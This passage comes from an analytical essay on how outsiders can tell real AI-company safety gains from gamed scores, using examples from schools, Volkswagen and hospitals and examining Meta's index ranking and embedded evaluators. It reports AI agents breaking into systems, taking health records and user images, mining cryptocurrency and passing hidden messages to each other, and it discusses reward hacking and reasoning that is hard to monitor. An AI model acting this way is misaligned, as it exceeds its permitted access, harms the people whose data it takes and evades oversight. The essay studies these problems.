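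In August, Meta confirmed a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Tom's Guide reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, the firm running the test, and hasn't named the affected company or explained what the model changed there. Without those details, readers can't judge from Meta's admission how much harm the model did.

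In the Australian case, the delay that matters most is between OpenAI's discovery and its warning to the victim. An agent opened public and non-public files in a database of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and wrote files to an internal server. The activity went back at least to March, and OpenAI told the Australian authorities on 10 September. *The Tireless Threat* puts OpenAI's discovery three months before that, but other reports put it in August, which would make the delay between ten days and six weeks. Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI oversight, also documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to take data from an Australian health agency, a university library and a public data site.

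Outsiders can't tell from the total delay alone whether a company was slow to find a problem or slow to disclose it. Anthropic's fourth case took about eight months to become public, but the company published it within weeks of finding it, so most of the delay came before discovery. If OpenAI did wait three months before telling Australia, it found the problem reasonably soon but was slow to disclose it. Outsiders need the dates of both the event and its discovery, and companies rarely publish both.

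None of these counts is complete. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) covered further unauthorised actions less than a week after Anthropic's report. Reuters used the findings of six independent investigators to identify ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to leave messages for one another, including a teacher's chemistry site. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most serious cases first and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

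Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure isn't comparable with the 100 organisations or with Anthropic's four cases, because there is no agreed way to count incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, and an agent leaving a comment on a wiki page is far less serious than one opening health records. A company could greatly shorten its list by grouping related events, without hiding anything.

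### Admissions against a company's interest

A company's statement is more believable when it hurts the company. OpenAI, for example, has stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can search that text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. The admission therefore gives customers reason to trust one of OpenAI's safeguards less.

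Outsiders can learn a good deal from a company's admission that monitoring has become harder, even if they can't check it. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it has. Perhaps 30% of companies would admit it if it were true, and perhaps 1% would report it by mistake if it weren't. An admission would then raise the probability that monitoring has become harder to 97%. Outsiders would learn little from an announcement that monitoring works as well as ever, because many companies would make it whether or not it was true.

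The admission about Astra is also useful because it gives customers who relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch misconduct a reason to limit what the model may do. FLI's reviewers already doubted that companies should depend on such monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

Some apparent admissions also serve the company. When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, it wrote that its tool had worked with little human help, which both warns about misuse and advertises the tool. Critics objected that the report lacked the technical detail security specialists would need to verify its claims. Whether or not Anthropic was honest, a false or exaggerated claim of this kind would hurt a company less than a false claim that its model is hard to monitor.

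A company that confirms a story after journalists have published it gives up very little, since a denial would probably fail. OpenAI's admission that its agents had moved at least 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside sites is stronger evidence of openness, because an outsider who found one of the images would have had difficulty connecting it to an OpenAI agent. OpenAI also acknowledged that it can't identify the people affected, and that their agreement to let it train models on their data didn't justify what the agents did. But the company was already under scrutiny and notifying dozens of organisations, so a later discovery would have looked like concealment.

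Alibaba was under less pressure of that kind when it reported on its cryptocurrency-mining agent. The company's own firewall had detected the activity on its machines, and its researchers could have left the episode out of a paper mainly about training agents. They included it and reported that the firewall, not the research team, had caught the agent.

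## What evidence separates improvement from gaming

Alibaba's admission is good evidence because a company that only wanted to look safe would probably have left it out. Outsiders can judge any piece of evidence the same way, by asking how likely it would be if the company had become safer and how likely if the company had only raised its score. The more the two likelihoods differ, the stronger the evidence. Six tests apply this reasoning to a company's conduct. Studies of schools, cars and emergency medicine that measured both an indicator and its goal show how well such tests work and how they can mislead.

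### Results on a measure nobody prepared for

If a company has become safer, it should also do better on a held-out measure, one that it did not know about or could not prepare for. If it has only learned to do well on the published tests, its held-out results should stay about the same.

Kentucky introduced a school test called KIRIS in the early 1990s and rewarded or penalised schools according to their scores. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics. Kentucky pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US federal test given to a sample of pupils in each state. Schools were not rewarded or penalised for their NAEP scores, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it.

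In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron checked Kentucky's gains on its state test, KIRIS, against NAEP, a national test. Fourth graders' reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, enough to put the average 1994 pupil ahead of about 77% of 1992 pupils. Their reading scores on NAEP did not improve. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gain on KIRIS was roughly four times as large. So the early reading gains look like gaming, while some of the mathematics gains were probably real.

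Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz later explained in Education Week (2008) that matching a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation, since KIRIS followed the state's own standards. To inflate scores, people need to be able to predict something about the next test, such as its content, format or scoring.

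Volkswagen's engineers could predict the laboratory test for exhaust fumes almost perfectly. In spring 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be to test its model in a setting the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

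Held-out measures can come about by accident. RAND researchers were studying teaching in a few Texas schools when they noticed that pupils' scores on the state test were oddly related to their scores on the researchers' own tests. They then compared statewide results with NAEP in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, which raised serious questions about the state's gains.

But a flat held-out measure doesn't prove gaming. Two tests of the same subject cover different things, so even real gains carry over only in part. For this reason, Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, thought that comparing trends on two tests was useful only when the trends differ very widely. Kentucky's reading scores meet that condition. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024 and found that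 two-year gains were on average about 0.05 standard deviations larger on state tests than on NAEP. Kentucky's gap was about fifteen times that.

The held-out measure may also be noisy. reardon and colleagues estimate that 45% of the variation in NAEP's two-year changes reflects real differences in progress. If a state's pupils improved by a typical amount (one standard deviation of the true changes), NAEP would still have about an 18% chance of showing no gain. State tests were biased upward but somewhat less noisy, and their trends correlated with NAEP's at 0.74 to 0.83 after correction for noise. In some cases a state test predicted the true change on NAEP better than NAEP's own result did, and the best estimates combined the two. By the same logic, outsiders who find that an AI company's published scores are inflated should correct them instead of discarding them.

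Outsiders also have to choose which held-out measure to rely on. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a very high rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tracker, but iAfrica also reports results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on that measure, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The two results come from different models, but Google's critics and admirers could each cite the one that supports their view. A rater can avoid this by announcing which measure will count before seeing any results.

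A measure is no longer held out once companies know that people use it. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work for testing specialists, describes Koretz's demonstration that evidence of a test's validity is inadequate if researchers gathered it when little depended on the scores. A benchmark that tracked safety well when only academics used it needs to be validated again once companies advertise their results on it.

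### Work that nobody scores

If a company has put more effort into safety, the practices that no rater scores, such as quickly repairing faults that its own staff report, should not decline. If it has moved people from those practices to the scored ones, the unscored practices should get worse. Koretz thinks test scores can become inflated in the same way even when every question is fair, because teachers give less time to untested material that matters just as much.

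The neighbouring work can be in the same subject as the scored work. Suppose there are 25 kinds of dangerous request, and a public benchmark covers 5 of them. A company trains its model until it refuses 95% of the requests on the benchmark, up from 70%, while its refusal rate on the other 20 kinds rises from 70% to 72%. The average over all 25 kinds rises by 6.6 points, to 76.6%, but the benchmark shows a gain of 25 points. Koretz and Hamilton recommend this sort of comparison as more sensitive than comparing overall trends. Researchers find out which specific skills improved and by how much, then ask whether those are the skills people have in mind when they read the score.

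A decline in unscored practices can be harmless. A company may drop an old test because a better one replaced it, or stop a training course that had no effect, and neither should count against it. Unscored practices can also hold up when a rise in the score means little, because a rich company can hire people to polish its benchmark results without taking anyone off other work.

### Clusters at deadlines and cut-offs

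If results cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold, somebody is probably aiming for it. Real safety work rarely finishes just when a rater needs it, and there is no reason for a model's true ability to help with a weapon to fall just short of the level at which its maker must add safeguards. England's emergency departments are a very clear example of such clustering, and they also show why it doesn't prove pure gaming.

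From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The target fell to 95% in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined $300 per late patient, while the average payment for treating a patient was $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a very large spike in patients leaving just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital without such a target had no spike.

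The hospitals had not simply changed the recorded times. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the waiting times, which should be evenly spread if nobody has altered them, and concluded that staff had probably misrecorded less than 1% of the times. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and hospitals willing to falsify records would have closed such a small gap.

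To measure the target's effect on patients, the economists had to estimate how long people would have waited without it. No systematic records existed from before the target, and because it applied everywhere, there were no hospitals to compare with. Instead, they sorted the waiting times into ten-minute groups, fitted a smooth curve to the groups far from the four-hour limit, and used the curve to estimate how many patients would otherwise have left between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes after arriving. The target cut waits by an estimated 21 minutes, or 8%, among the patients it affected. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target waited an average of 59 minutes less.

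The economists then had to separate two reasons why patients who left just before the limit might differ from others. Patients with long waits tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward changes the mix, even if doctors treat everybody as before. Doctors may also make different decisions because of the target, which the economists call the distortion effect. Suppose 80 patients would have left before the limit anyway, 30% of whom are admitted to a ward, and the target adds 20 patients, 50% of whom would have been admitted in any case. The mix alone gives an admission rate of 34%. If the actual rate is 40%, the other 6 points are the distortion effect.

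The target did distort care. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, many apparently just to meet the target, since the extra patients received little treatment on the wards. Government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients whose waits the target affected. Gruber and colleagues reported the same main figures when they published the study in an economics journal in 2023.

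To find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved lives, the economists compared groups of patients. Among patients grouped by how ill they were, the target shortened waits by different amounts but raised admissions about equally. Among those grouped by how crowded the wards were, it raised admissions by different amounts but shortened waits about equally. Deaths fell more in groups whose waits fell more, and most of the fall was in conditions that benefit from fast treatment. The economists conceded in an article for the economic research website VoxEU that this comparison isn't causal.

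The study's main result also depends on the assumption that the patients staff hurried through were typical of those who would have waited longer than four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier ones, that choice would explain part of the fall in deaths. Checks on patients' age and other characteristics supported the assumption, but illness missing from the records could still have affected the result. The study covers 2011 to 2013, so its results can't be used to excuse the hospitals that left patients in ambulances in the target's early years.

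Even so, it is strong evidence that a visible distortion can accompany a real gain. An outsider who saw only the spike at four hours and the needless admissions would have concluded that hospitals were gaming the target, and missed that the target was probably saving lives.

Clustered policy changes at AI companies need the same care. Suppose a company changes six safety policies in a year, and five of the changes fall in the eight weeks before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stops gathering evidence for its index. If the dates were random, the chance of five or more falling in those weeks would be about 1 in 2,200, so the company is almost certainly working to the deadline. But a company that sincerely wants to act on the index's advice would also want to finish in time. Outsiders learn more from what the company does next, such as whether it applies the new policies to the first model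 it releases after the deadline.

Results that cluster at a cut-off are more suspicious than results that cluster at a deadline. Suppose a safety framework requires expensive safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, and five models in a row score between 17% and 19%. The company may have tested each model until it got a low score, or trained it to fail those particular tasks. It may also have deliberately made its models less capable in that area, which would be an improvement. Testing the models on held-out dangerous tasks could distinguish these explanations.

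### Costs that a careless company would avoid

A cheap change is weak evidence of improvement because careful and careless companies can both afford it. Suppose a better safety grade is worth 5 units of profit to any company. Publishing a policy costs 1, so every company publishes one. Letting outside auditors block releases costs 30 each time they block one. If a careful company's models fail the audit 10% of the time and a careless company's fail 30% of the time, the expected cost is 3 for the careful company and 9 for the careless one, so only the careful company will accept the audits for the sake of the grade.

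The arrangement is better evidence still if the company can't easily cancel it. A legal duty or a multi-year contract with the auditors is hard to undo, but a company can quickly rewrite a policy on its own website, and the companies that weakened their promises to pause didn't need anyone else's permission.

A company that spends heavily on a change clearly wants something, but it may only want the grade. England's hospitals bought computer systems that tracked every patient's wait and hired staff to monitor the times. The systems would have been just as useful for finding patients to admit needlessly as for treating people faster. Some of the most useful changes are cheap. Deleting a clause that forbids former staff to criticise the company costs almost nothing and may matter more than creating a large new department.

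### Rules that hold when they hurt

We would expect a company that has really changed to sometimes give up money to follow its safety rules, and one that keeps the rules only for its reputation to set them aside whenever they interfere with business. Volkswagen's emissions controls worked in the laboratory, where the company needed approval, but its software turned them down on the road, where running them in full would have used more fuel in one car and more exhaust-cleaning fluid in another.

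According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 all four gradually dropped the bans and sought defence partnerships. The bans lasted until they stood in the way of valuable customers, so an outsider who had counted them as lasting safeguards would have been wrong. The reversals don't show that the bans were insincere, because a company may also change its mind on the merits, for instance because it thinks democracies need better weapons than their rivals.

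Companies' positions on legislation are also evidence. Future of Life Institute staff concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. A company that supports safety in speeches may have good objections to a particular bill that would require it, but that explanation becomes harder to believe if the company opposes every such bill.

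Outsiders may have to wait a long time to see a safety rule delay a release. Suppose a sound rule would delay one release in ten. A company with that rule would still have a 59% chance of making five releases without a delay, so five on-time releases are little evidence either way. After twenty releases, the chance falls to 12%, and a rule that has never caused a delay begins to look ineffective, unless the models really were safe. A delay can also mislead, since a company can blame safety for a delay it needed for commercial reasons. The pauses of 2026 followed public incidents and came during official investigations, so the companies may have had business reasons to pause.

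### What remains when attention moves on

If a company has changed how it works in response to an indicator, the change should last after the indicator is dropped, whereas effort aimed only at the score should stop. FLI dropped two tests of resistance to attack after its Summer 2025 edition, so anybody could run those tests on the companies' current models to see whether their resistance has held up. A higher score alone would not show real improvement, because the models' general ability has risen since then, but a lower score would be hard to explain unless the earlier effort had been aimed at the score.

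How quickly scores rise over time can also help separate improvement from gaming. Theories of score inflation suggest that scores on a new test should climb fastest in its first years, while teachers learn its format. reardon and colleagues mention this as a reason to expect larger gains on state tests than on NAEP. But real improvement often starts quickly too, because people fix the easiest problems first.

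How large an improvement appears may depend on when outsiders measure it. In the English study, the fall in deaths was 14% when measured after 30 days but only 3% after a year, mainly because more patients had died by then regardless of how long they had waited.

Fourth graders' reading in Kentucky had not improved by 1994 on NAEP, the held-out measure, but it was higher in 1998. Critics noted that schools had excluded pupils with disabilities from the 1998 test, which could raise the average without anyone reading better. *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (Wise, 1999) examined how much this mattered. According to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), comparing the excluded fourth graders with similar pupils who had taken the state's own test showed that the gains were as large as first reported. The state test therefore helped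 confirm the NAEP result, even though its own scores were inflated.

The later gain may have come from the reforms that included the state test, but a single gain in one subject and grade is weak evidence that Kentucky's schools improved overall. The Hoover Institution chapter *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* calls the gain the only bright spot in the state's NAEP results, which had mostly risen less than other states'. Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat through the 1990s.

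### Which evidence reveals which Goodhart effect

| Goodhart effect | Evidence that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Repeat the same test with fresh errors. Lucky scores fall back towards the average. | New votes on Arena wear away a lucky score |
| Extremal | Compare the score with the goal separately among the highest scorers. The link holds for ordinary scores and fails at the top. | HELM Safety's top scores don't match the Current Harms grades (weak evidence) |
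| Causal | Use a different test of the same goal. The known score rises and the other stays flat, or unscored work gets worse. | Kentucky's reading scores on KIRIS and NAEP |
| Adversarial | Test without warning or in disguise, and look for clusters at cut-offs. Results are good only when the company knows that somebody is judging it. | Volkswagen's cars on the road |

Any of the four effects could explain a flat held-out measure, so the order in which outsiders gather this evidence matters. Repeating the original test comes first because it takes little effort and shows whether the high score was luck. If the score holds up, a different test shows whether it reflects more than skill at one format. If the company does well on that too, testing without warning shows whether it behaves the same way when it doesn't expect to be observed. To detect extremal effects, outsiders need results for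 average companies as well as the best.

### Putting the evidence together

Real cases usually produce some evidence on each side. Bayes' rule combines it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company improved ÷ chance if it gamed)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours improvement, and one below 1 favours gaming. The example below uses invented figures. Outsiders start out thinking improvement and gaming are equally likely. They then learn that the company has published a whistleblowing policy, that its results have risen on a held-out measure, and that an employee has complained of retaliation.

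| Evidence | Chance if improved | Chance if gamed | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 | 50% |
| Published policy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Held-out measure rises | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 81% |
| Retaliation complaint | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 63% |

The policy barely changes the probability, because most companies that game the index would publish one too. The held-out measure changes it much more. If that measure had not risen, its ratio would have been 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38, and the probability after the first two items would have been 31% instead of 81%.

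The complaint cancels much of the increase in the probability of improvement, but how much depends on the company's size. In a company with 100,000 employees, somebody will probably complain whatever the company does. If the chance of a complaint were 0.4 under improvement and 0.5 under gaming, the ratio would be 0.8, and the final probability of improvement would be 77% instead of 63%. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought gaming three times as likely as improvement would end at a 36% probability of improvement, using the figures in the table.

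Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each item adds new information. Suppose a second held-out test also rises, and its ratio would be 3.5 by itself. Starting from even odds, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 12.25, or a 92% probability of real improvement. But if general ability drives both tests, the second was likely to rise once the first had, perhaps with a chance of 0.9 for a company that had improved and 0.8 for one that had gamed. The second test's ratio is then only about 1.1, and the probability is 80%. Ten newspaper articles about one policy likewise count as one piece of evidence, as do a high score and the survey answer on which reviewers based it.

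The calculation also treats real improvement and gaming as mutually exclusive, although both can occur, as they did in England's hospitals. Its result is best read as the probability that some real improvement occurred, and it doesn't estimate how large that improvement was.

### Meta's rise from sixth to fourth

Meta moved from sixth place in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 index to fourth in Summer 2026, while its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Over the same period, the two companies just ahead of it dropped, xAI from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, and it would also have come fourth with its new score if xAI and Z.ai had not dropped. Its higher rank is therefore weak evidence of how much Meta did.

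The rise in score is a better starting point, though it is small. Meta gained 0.22 points, which is not unusual given that changes between the two editions had a standard deviation of about 0.25. But most other companies' scores fell, and if the reviewers had become stricter, Meta's real progress would be larger than its score suggests. Its gain was 0.26 relative to the top three companies, which lost 0.04 on average. It was 0.58 relative to the four companies that ranked below Meta in July and that FLI graded both times, which lost 0.36 on average. Outsiders don't know which group Meta should be compared with.

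The domain grades show where the points came from. The December grades are those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025):

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Approximate effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | +0.05 |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | −0.10 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | +0.07 |
| Existential Safety | F | F | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | D | D+ | +0.05 |
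| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | +0.10 |

These effects add up to 0.17. Letters are coarser than the scores behind them, which accounts for the rest of the 0.22.

The largest gain is in Information Sharing, where Meta answered FLI's survey for the first time. Answering took little effort, and the answers also gave reviewers new material on Meta's whistleblowing rules. The rises in Information Sharing and in Governance and Accountability are therefore weak evidence of greater safety, and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement counts against the latter.

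Risk Assessment offers better evidence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta ran more internal and external tests than before, although it did not test whether its model manipulates people. The company also pays outsiders who find weaknesses linked to catastrophic risks. Tests and rewards cost money, and tests can produce unwelcome results.

Meta's new safety framework is mixed. It explains in more detail how the company identifies risks, and one reviewer praised its "strong threat modeling". But reviewers also found that it covers a narrower range of risks, leaves thresholds undisclosed, gives the board no power over releases and doesn't adequately address chemical and biological risks. The framework also weakens Meta's promise to pause, which is the part most likely to cost the company money. Meta published the framework as legal deadlines approached, so it may be a response to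 the law more than to the index.

There is little held-out evidence on Meta. FLI had no benchmark results for Muse Spark, and the Gray Swan tracker results that iAfrica reported include none for Meta. The closest substitute is the pair of Current Harms indicators that FLI added in 2026, because Meta couldn't have prepared for them in earlier editions. Meta's grade in that domain fell. This is weak evidence against Meta, because the jury finding over children's safety that one reviewer cited concerns past conduct, so outsiders can learn little from it about what changed between December and July.

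Meta probably tests its models more than it did in 2025, and it certainly discloses more. Nobody outside the company has shown that its models or products are safer. It is still unclear whether any of the new tests changed or delayed a release, whether Meta would have run them without the new laws, and whether it will keep running them. Independent results for Muse Spark and its successor would help only a little with the first two questions, because the answers depend on decisions inside the company that few outsiders can examine. The next edition of the index will provide the first evidence on whether Meta keeps running the tests.

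## Who can gather the evidence, and how to build better measures

Outsiders can't see how Meta makes its decisions, but any researcher can run a new benchmark on a released model. Outsiders can do part of each of the six tests of improvement using public material, but the rest requires access.

| Test | What public material can show | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | How a released model does on a new test | How an unreleased model behaves |
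| Unscored work | Whether a model improved on requests that the benchmark leaves out | Whether staff dropped other safety work to raise the score |
| Clusters | Dates of policy changes, and published results near a threshold | How many test runs came before the published one |
| Cost | Announced contracts and legal duties | Budgets and staff time |
| Rules that hold when they hurt | Announced delays | Releases that went ahead over staff objections |
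| Lasting change | Results on benchmarks that raters have dropped | Whether a team hired for a rating still has any influence |

Access matters partly because a model can do harm before its release, as the head of Apollo Research has argued. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that much of the risk depends on procedures, such as whether the company monitors every use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of evaluation, but the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion.

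### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see what the team sees.

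OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who may publish | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR, without approval | Anthropic can redact narrow categories. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. |
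| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | SecureBio, only with Anthropic's approval | Narrow scope |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo, after OpenAI has requested redactions | Findings from talks with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception | Transluce, after OpenAI has requested redactions | No published results on models that only OpenAI's staff can use |

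The companies don't pay all of these evaluators. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Anthropic discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

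METR's position at Anthropic is close to what Amodei promised, but OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and its pilot lasts only six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months of "scoped" access. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

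The limit on conversations could matter a great deal. Suppose three of 200 employees know about a fault, and the assessors may talk freely to 40. A random selection of 40 would have about a 51% chance of including none of the three. A company that knew of the fault could make sure to leave all three out.

In the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but points out that OpenAI tied them to a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. This falls short of the pledge, but it isn't yet gaming because outsiders can read the narrower terms. It would become gaming if OpenAI or a rater counted the pilots as the access that Altman promised. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which has given that access to only one of its evaluators. Either company could end its programme, because no law requires one.

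### Audits, regulators and courts

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. A company could therefore meet the pledge by working with an evaluator that sees very little.

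Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Yearly audits are slow for this industry, since a company that releases a major model every three months would release about four between audits. They also give companies a date to prepare for. In financial auditing, the audited company normally hires and pays the auditor, and if AI auditing develops in the same way, AI companies will choose their own examiners. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, which was not yet operating in late 2026. A registry could help outsiders see who the auditors are, but being listed is not evidence of the quality of an auditor's work.

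The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and it can test the models itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission, not the company, decides when to test and chooses the experts. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission must protect trade secrets, however, so the public may learn that a company passed or failed without seeing the evidence.

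Courts can also force companies to hand over internal documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case continues, staff may have to testify under oath. But a lawsuit covers only the conduct in dispute and usually begins after the harm.

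### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees see more than any auditor, and outsiders can get their evidence for free, but giving it may seriously harm the employee. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

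Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but either way the dismissals could make staff more guarded with evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. An employee who takes a concern to METR may therefore be less protected than one who takes it to the attorney general.

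### Can companies capture their evaluators?

If evaluators depend on the companies they judge, their reports are one more indicator that companies can game. A company could do this without threatening or bribing anyone, even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict, with an 80% chance of finding a serious fault, and half are lenient, with a 30% chance. A company has such a fault every year and keeps only the evaluators that miss it. After one year, 78% of the evaluators it keeps are lenient, and after two years, 92% are.

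The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has proposed protections in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Accenture's work at Anthropic doesn't meet the second condition, because the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but a harsh report could still harm a partnership it wants to keep.

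The forum's own members face a similar objection. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that donors linked to the AI industry fund many of them and that staff move between evaluators, donors and AI companies. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard. The standard's employment check overlooks pending job offers, and donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope that the company will invite it back.

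These ties give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but don't show that they have been. METR helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe might also prefer alarming reports to lenient ones. A stronger concern is that evaluators with the same donors and former colleagues may make the same mistakes, which would make agreement among twelve of them weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent organisations.

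An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that changing who hires auditors can help. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI safety is harder to recheck than factory emissions, but a public body could assign evaluators, pay them from fees charged to all AI companies and have a second evaluator repeat part of the work.

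### Why a good measure requires knowing causes

Even an independent evaluator with full access has to decide what to measure. Miller and colleagues proved that this is as hard as working out what causes the goal. Their theorem is about a method that works for any set of features and any goal. Given past data and how hard each feature is to change, the method finds a scoring rule that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists.

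Suppose somebody has such a method. In past data, companies with longer safety reports also test their models more thoroughly, and the two are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The method can settle this in four steps:

1. Treat thorough testing as the goal and report length as the feature that companies can change.
2. Set the costs so that companies can change the length of their reports for free, while any other change costs more than the best score could be worth.
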